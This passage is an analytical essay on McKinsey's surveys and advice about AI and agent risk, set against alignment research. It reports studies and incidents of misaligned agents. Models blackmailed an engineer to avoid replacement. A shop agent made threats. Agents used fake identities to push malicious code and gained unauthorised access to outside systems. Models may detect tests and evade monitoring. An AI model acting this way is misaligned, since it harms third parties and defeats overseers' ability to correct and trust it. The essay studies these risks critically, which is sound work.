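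McKinsey's commercial interest also matters, because the earlier survey counted professional services, which the firm sells, as part of planned investment in responsible AI. Given that interest, an association alone is not enough reason to accept the firm's conclusion that its customers should spend more.

### Which risks companies work on

In its other series, the State of AI surveys, McKinsey has asked since 2019 which AI risks organisations consider relevant and which they are working to reduce. The results from 2019 to 2022 are reasonably comparable because the same two risks appear throughout and McKinsey asked only people whose organisations had adopted AI.

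| Year | Fairness: relevant | Fairness: working on it | Explainability: relevant | Explainability: working on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 26% | 13% | 39% | 19% |
| 2020 | 24% | 14% | 41% | 25% |
| 2021 | 29% | 19% | 41% | 27% |
| 2022 | 30% | 17% | 37% | 22% |

The first two rows come from McKinsey's 2020 survey. The third comes from VentureBeat's *Stanford report shows that ethics challenge continue to dog AI field*, which gives no year for the figures, but they are presumably from 2021, when McKinsey reported growing attention to fairness. The last comes from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, which reprinted McKinsey's data.

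McKinsey devoted an article to fairness in 2019, but companies made little progress on it at first. In 2020 Roger Burkhardt, a McKinsey partner, found this surprising, given the public attention to racial bias and to job advertisements aimed at particular age groups. The share of respondents reporting work on fairness rose only from 14% in 2020 to 17% in 2022, which could easily be chance with samples of 1,151 and 744 people. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2022* (2022) reported no substantial increase in the mitigation of any listed risk since 2019. Cybersecurity stayed far ahead, at 51% in 2022, as one would expect if companies act mainly out of self-interest.

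McKinsey asked in 2021 why companies did not address relevant risks. The most common answer was that they lacked the capacity to deal with all of them and had to prioritise. Among companies earning less from AI, 29% did not know how exposed they were. The European bank's exercise would be a sensible first step for at least those companies.

More companies seem to have acted since then. According to IDM's *McKinsey*, a news report on the 2025 State of AI survey, organisations were working on an average of four AI risks, up from two in 2022. Privacy, explainability, reputation and regulatory compliance were among the risks with the largest increases. But McKinsey's list of risks grew from ten in 2022 to fifteen in 2026, and people tend to select more options when they are offered more. The 2026 list also splits cybersecurity in two and adds unauthorised or unintended actions by AI, so totals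 from different years need to be compared with care.

None of these surveys measures how much work a company does. A bank that tests every model for bias and a firm that held one meeting about bias can both answer that they are working on fairness.

Tinkoff and colleagues also compared the organisations that profit most from AI with the rest. These "high performers" were much more likely to be working to address unauthorised actions and attackers' use of AI to exploit technical weaknesses. There were only 92 high performers, against 1,429 others, so any percentage for the group could be off by about ten points. High performers were also more than three times as likely as others to be using agents at scale in most parts of the business. A company with more agents has more unauthorised actions to worry about, which could explain the difference even if high performers are no better managed.

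### Where the 80% figure comes from

In an October 2025 article on deploying AI agents, McKinsey states that 80% of organisations have encountered risky behaviour from agents, such as exposing data improperly or entering systems without authorisation. That is ten times the share that reported an AI incident in McKinsey's survey a few months later.

A McKinsey podcast wrongly attributes the 80% to "our research". The article's footnote credits a survey by SailPoint, a security company whose software controls who and what can access a business's systems. SailPoint therefore has a reason to publicise badly behaved agents, just as McKinsey has a reason to publicise the value of responsible AI.

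The two surveys also differed in their respondents and questions. SailPoint asked IT professionals whether agents had done things they were not supposed to do. McKinsey asked people involved in AI governance, risk and investment whether their organisation had suffered an AI incident. An agent opening a confidential file by mistake would count in the first survey, but it might not count in the second if nobody outside the IT department heard about it or if the company did not consider it serious enough to call an incident. A third question, in the 2025 State of AI survey, produced a figure between the two. IDM reported that 51% of respondents had seen at least one negative consequence of AI use, most often inaccuracy.

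All three figures could therefore be accurate. The 80% is a reasonable warning that agents often overstep their limits, but it does not mean that four in five companies have been harmed. It may also be a poor guide to companies that have barely started with agents. Even in mid-2026, only 40% of respondents from large organisations and 22% from smaller ones told Tinkoff and colleagues they were using agents at scale.

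## AI agents and the safety of advanced systems

Neither of the 2019 articles discusses AI agents, and both say very little about advanced AI of any kind. Cheatham and colleagues mention "general intelligence" (AI that could do most intellectual work as well as a person) only once, in a paragraph about the technology's benefits, where they call it a "holy grail" that may or may not be possible. The "existential crisis" in their last sentence is a crisis for the company, whereas people who work on AI safety usually use "existential" for dangers to humanity as a whole. Silberg and Manyika only point readers to the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers and others drew up at a conference in California in 2017. A few of those principles concern catastrophic risks and superintelligence, but the MGI article is about bias and does not discuss them.

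This choice was defensible for readers buying credit models and sales tools. But researchers had already begun describing a kind of failure that none of the controls in the April article would reliably catch.

### Learning the wrong goal

In June 2019, the same month as the MGI article, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* what goal a trained system would actually pursue. Programmers choose an objective, which is a score for how well a neural network does, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network until it scores well, so nobody writes its behaviour line by line. Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that the resulting network might itself search through possible plans for those that best serve some goal. That goal would be one that happened to produce good scores in training, even though nobody had written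 it down.

Their example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door happens to be red. The programmers' objective is

O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, 0 otherwise

but in these mazes another objective gives exactly the same scores:

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, 0 otherwise

Training cannot distinguish between the two objectives. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent that had learned O_alt would go past the door to a red object. This is worse than incompetence because the agent would still be good at solving mazes but would use that skill to pursue the wrong objective.

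Hubinger and colleagues also compare this to evolution, though only as an "evocative analogy". Evolution selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who may decide not to have children. They worried more about *deceptive alignment*, in which a system models the training objective well enough to satisfy it as a means to some other goal. Good behaviour in training would then be poor evidence of good behaviour later.

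*Misalignment*, an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend, can therefore arise in two ways. The programmers may choose an objective that doesn't match what they want, as with the hospital software. Hubinger and colleagues call this an outer alignment problem, and a careful charter might have revealed the mismatch. An inner alignment problem arises when the objective is right but the system learns a different goal. A charter doesn't help with this, because the company's objective is already right, and testing helps only if the tests include a case like the blue door.

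In 2019 this was theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues did not run an experiment with the maze, and they wrote that the conditions under which such systems arise are "very poorly understood". So an executive with a limited budget had good reason to deal with biased lending first.

### From chatbots to "digital insiders"

Five years later McKinsey still treated the larger argument about AI mainly as a business problem. *Implementing generative AI with speed and safety*, a 2024 article that McKinsey (2025) reprinted in a collection on risk management, mentions debates on the "possibility and desirability" of developing AI. McKinsey's concern is that these debates, along with risks such as bias and misinformation, could lead companies to pause their experiments or give the technology a lower priority. McKinsey doesn't consider whether any of the objections might be right. Although few of the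 article's readers could settle whether anyone should build advanced AI, all of them could decide whether to wait before using it for a particular job, and for some jobs waiting may be right.

The article sorts the risks of generative AI into eight categories, including fairness, privacy, intellectual property and security. None covers a system that pursues an unintended goal. One category groups "societal risk" with breaking regulations and damaging the company's reputation.

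The 2024 article is more useful on what a company can control. It divides companies into makers, which build large general-purpose models; shapers, which customise them; and takers, which use them unchanged. Many companies have no access to the underlying model, so McKinsey suggests safeguards around it. For example, a chatbot that answers employees' questions about their benefits can ask for missing details, search only approved documents and cite them in its reply. These safeguards suit a system whose answers a person can check before acting on them.

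The main change in McKinsey's *Deploying agentic AI with safety and security*, published in October 2025, is that an agent may act before anyone has checked. The article compares agents to "digital insiders" because, like employees, they work inside a company's systems with some degree of authority. They can cause harm unintentionally, "through poor alignment", or deliberately if an attacker has compromised them. The article describes five new risks and gives an example of each.

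| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Chained vulnerabilities: one agent's flaw spreads to others | An agent records a loan applicant's debt as income, and the agents that score and approve the loan rely on it |
| Cross-agent task escalation: a malicious agent exploits the trust of others | A compromised scheduling agent obtains patient records by presenting its request as a doctor's |
| Synthetic-identity risk: an attacker impersonates an agent | A forged claims-processing agent gets access to insurance histories |
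| Untraceable data leakage: agents exchange data that nobody logs | A customer support agent sends an outside fraud-detection agent personal details it doesn't need |
| Data corruption propagation: poor data affects decisions down the line | An agent mislabels clinical-trial results, which distorts the analysis and the reports to regulators |

The five examples are plausible and explain the risks well to a reader who has never used an agent, but they are all hypothetical, so they provide no evidence of how often such failures happen. The loan and clinical-trial examples also describe much the same failure, an early mistake that later agents accept.

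More importantly, each of the five involves either an honest mistake or an attacker, and none is a case of misalignment. McKinsey names "poor alignment" as a source of harm but returns to it only briefly, in advice to guard against "misaligned objectives" and to review whether agents still serve their intended purpose.

McKinsey presents its advice on AI agents as questions for technology leaders. A company should keep an inventory of all its agents, including pilots, that records each one's owner, the model it runs on, the data it can reach and the other agents it depends on. It should give agents identities and limited access rights, as it does with staff. It should log their prompts, decisions, intermediate reasoning and outputs as well as their actions. It should have a fallback plan for every critical agent, with a way to shut it down and a closed environment that keeps any damage from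 spreading. McKinsey also wants companies to rehearse the worst cases, including an agent that departs from its objective or is "intentionally malicious".

This is good advice, but it becomes harder to follow as the number of agents grows. According to a sidebar in the McKinsey reprint, many institutions will soon go from dozens of uses of generative AI to thousands. The firm's clients are therefore giving up individual reviews and sorting uses into types, such as content generation or data categorisation, each with a standard set of controls. Only uses that fit no type get a full review. This saves work, but two uses of the same type can carry very different risks. In McKinsey's podcast *Trust in the age of agents*, the firm's partner Rich Isenberg gives the example of a data analyst agent that one employee uses on highly sensitive data and another uses on harmless data. He concludes that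 the agent needs two different policies.

### Two experiments and their retelling

When the podcast's host, Lucia Rahilly, asked for an example of risky behaviour by agents, Isenberg described two experiments by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The better-known experiment tested whether models would resort to blackmail.

Nolan (2025) reported in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Anthropic first placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, with access to the company's emails. The emails showed that the model was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The researchers had left the model no real options except to accept being replaced or attempt blackmail. Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1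 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme version, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", most models took actions that led to an executive's death.

These rates show that many models would do serious harm in a situation designed to invite it. As Anthropic itself said, the rates are not estimates of how often an agent in a real company will blackmail someone, since a real agent can usually raise an objection or find another way to do its job.

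Isenberg's version is broadly right, and he did call the tests simulations. But he said that the agent "independently mined" the executive's personal emails, which suggests more initiative than Nolan's account does. In that account, the agent found the affair in company emails that the researchers had given it. Isenberg also didn't mention that the agent's choices were restricted, which listeners need to know to judge what the result means for an ordinary business.

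In Anthropic's later paper *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the blackmail largely to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools to use. They believe that in an unfamiliar scenario with tools, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. It misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. The blackmail is therefore not clear evidence of the hidden goals that Hubinger and colleagues feared, but it does support their broader point that good behaviour in the situations used for training may not carry over to others.

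Attempts to fix the problem support this too. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios very like the tests. Its average rate of misaligned behaviour across three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also gave good ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. They achieved the same improvement with a much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, and this training was also more likely to carry over to new situations. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed but still misbehaved more often than later models in situations far from that training, so a customer who saw only its blackmail score would have overestimated its safety.

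The problem has persisted. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more failures in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

Isenberg's other example departs further from its source. In his telling, a person posing as a customer repeatedly asked an agent whether it was a computer or a human. The agent insisted that it was human and "threatened to show up at the customer's front door" in a blue coat and a red tie. It is clear from the clothes that he was describing the shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, but Anthropic's 2025 account includes no one posing as a customer, no front door and no threat to a customer.

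For about a month, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, little more than a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees. The AI safety company Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without telling the model, also acted as the wholesaler. The agent refused requests for harmful items and was good at finding suppliers, but it managed the shop poorly and the shop lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid.

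On 31 March 2025 the agent referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders "in person", wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, the agent tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It returned to normal after falsely concluding that someone had altered it as an April Fool's joke.

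Rahilly then told listeners that both examples "were simulated". The blackmail study was, but the shop sold real goods to real people, even though parts of the arrangement were artificial. The difference matters because the shop is closer to what a company would face. Its agent did harm by being gullible, careless with money and briefly confused, though the podcast made it sound menacing.

Isenberg concluded that the scariest failures are the ones a company can't reconstruct because it kept no log. The shop episode suggests that a log is not always enough to explain a failure. Anthropic had the agent's messages and internal notes and could describe what happened almost hour by hour, but still did not understand what triggered the episode or how the agent recovered.

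Later in the podcast, Rahilly asked what new risks might come from artificial general intelligence and quantum computing. Isenberg answered with five questions that boards should ask about the agents they have now. Four largely repeat the October 2025 advice on inventories, access, logs and fallback plans, and the other is about how the company matches each agent's autonomy to the risk. The questions are sensible, but they don't address the risks Rahilly asked about. Isenberg was less precise about more distant dangers. He compared an agent's intelligence to a toddler's, and cited the film *The Terminator* as one idea of the worst that could happen. The toddler comparison is fair for the shopkeeper, but not for a model that works out whom to blackmail. Neither remark helps a board judge how likely serious misalignment is, or what a more capable agent would require that a present one does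 not.

### When an agent's target is a stranger

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol with safety filters off. AISI found 19 instances in 122 attempts where agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to its technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Incident Report*. Agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to approve it, as Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

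The institute was partly at fault. Cyber Daily reported that AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. AISI also had not told the models to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. An ordinary company could easily make both mistakes. Employees often give unclear or impossible tasks, and a business that buys an agent is at least as likely as a government safety institute to assume that the developer has trained it not to deceive strangers.

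Anthropic has also assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to third parties' systems. It found three by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations. To save time, it gave the search to AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from models that also had internet access. Anthropic found those transcripts in August 2026, and they contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January and gone unnoticed for about seven months.

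### How far a company's point of view goes

McKinsey reasonably writes for companies that deploy AI. Most of them will never train a large model, so advice on how to train one safely would be useless to them. But they can decide what an agent may read, whom it may contact and which actions need approval. An agent that can't open the payroll files can't leak them, whether it makes a mistake, falls under an attacker's control or pursues a goal that nobody intended. In the blackmail scenario, requiring a person to approve sensitive emails would probably have stopped the threat, even with the alignment problem unsolved. McKinsey's ordinary security advice is also safety advice, even where the firm doesn't present it that way.

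Companies also have to start with the harms they know about. The hospital software misranked real patients on a large scale, while Hubinger and colleagues' maze was a thought experiment and the blackmail took place in an invented company. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2019, because agents have since broken into real systems.

But a company will protect outsiders only as far as their losses become its own. Suppose a company's agent, rather than AISI's, had pressured the maintainer of that software project. The maintainer was not a customer and might never have learned who was behind the fake accounts. If the company applied the Hand formula only to its own expected losses, even a cheap precaution might not seem worth its cost. Better internal risk management would not fix this, because the calculation would be correct from the company's point of view. Either a law would have to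 make the company pay for other people's losses, or its leaders would have to decide to count them.

Deployers also can't inspect the training that shapes an agent's behaviour. The gap Kutasov and colleagues found was in Anthropic's training data, so no customer could have seen it and only Anthropic could fill it. McKinsey asks that agents from outside suppliers meet the same security, governance and ethical requirements as a company's own systems. That standard is weak if the company's own agents run on the same suppliers' models. A buyer would learn more by asking the developer how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations and whether the developer trained it on the tests it now passes.

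Good test results may not show that an agent is safe. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests. Better training could explain the improvement, but the models could also have recognised that they were being tested. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an extreme case, an "agentic insider threat" that behaves well in every evaluation and misbehaves only in use. The survey concludes that no test before deployment can detect such an agent. This is true only because of how the survey defines the threat, and a real agent might well reveal itself in testing. The possibility still weakens McKinsey's approach, which relies on observing how agents behave. Isenberg advises companies to give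 agents little autonomy at first and extend it once monitoring shows that they behave predictably. If an agent behaves well because it detects the monitoring, its record is weak evidence of how it will behave when the monitoring stops.

Isenberg wants permanent monitoring, and since a small team can't keep up with agents that work day and night, he wants the same technology to do it. But the monitor may share the weaknesses of the agent it watches. Anthropic warned after the shop experiment that agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons. A company can reduce that risk by using another developer's model as the monitor, and by firmly limiting an agent's access however well it has behaved.
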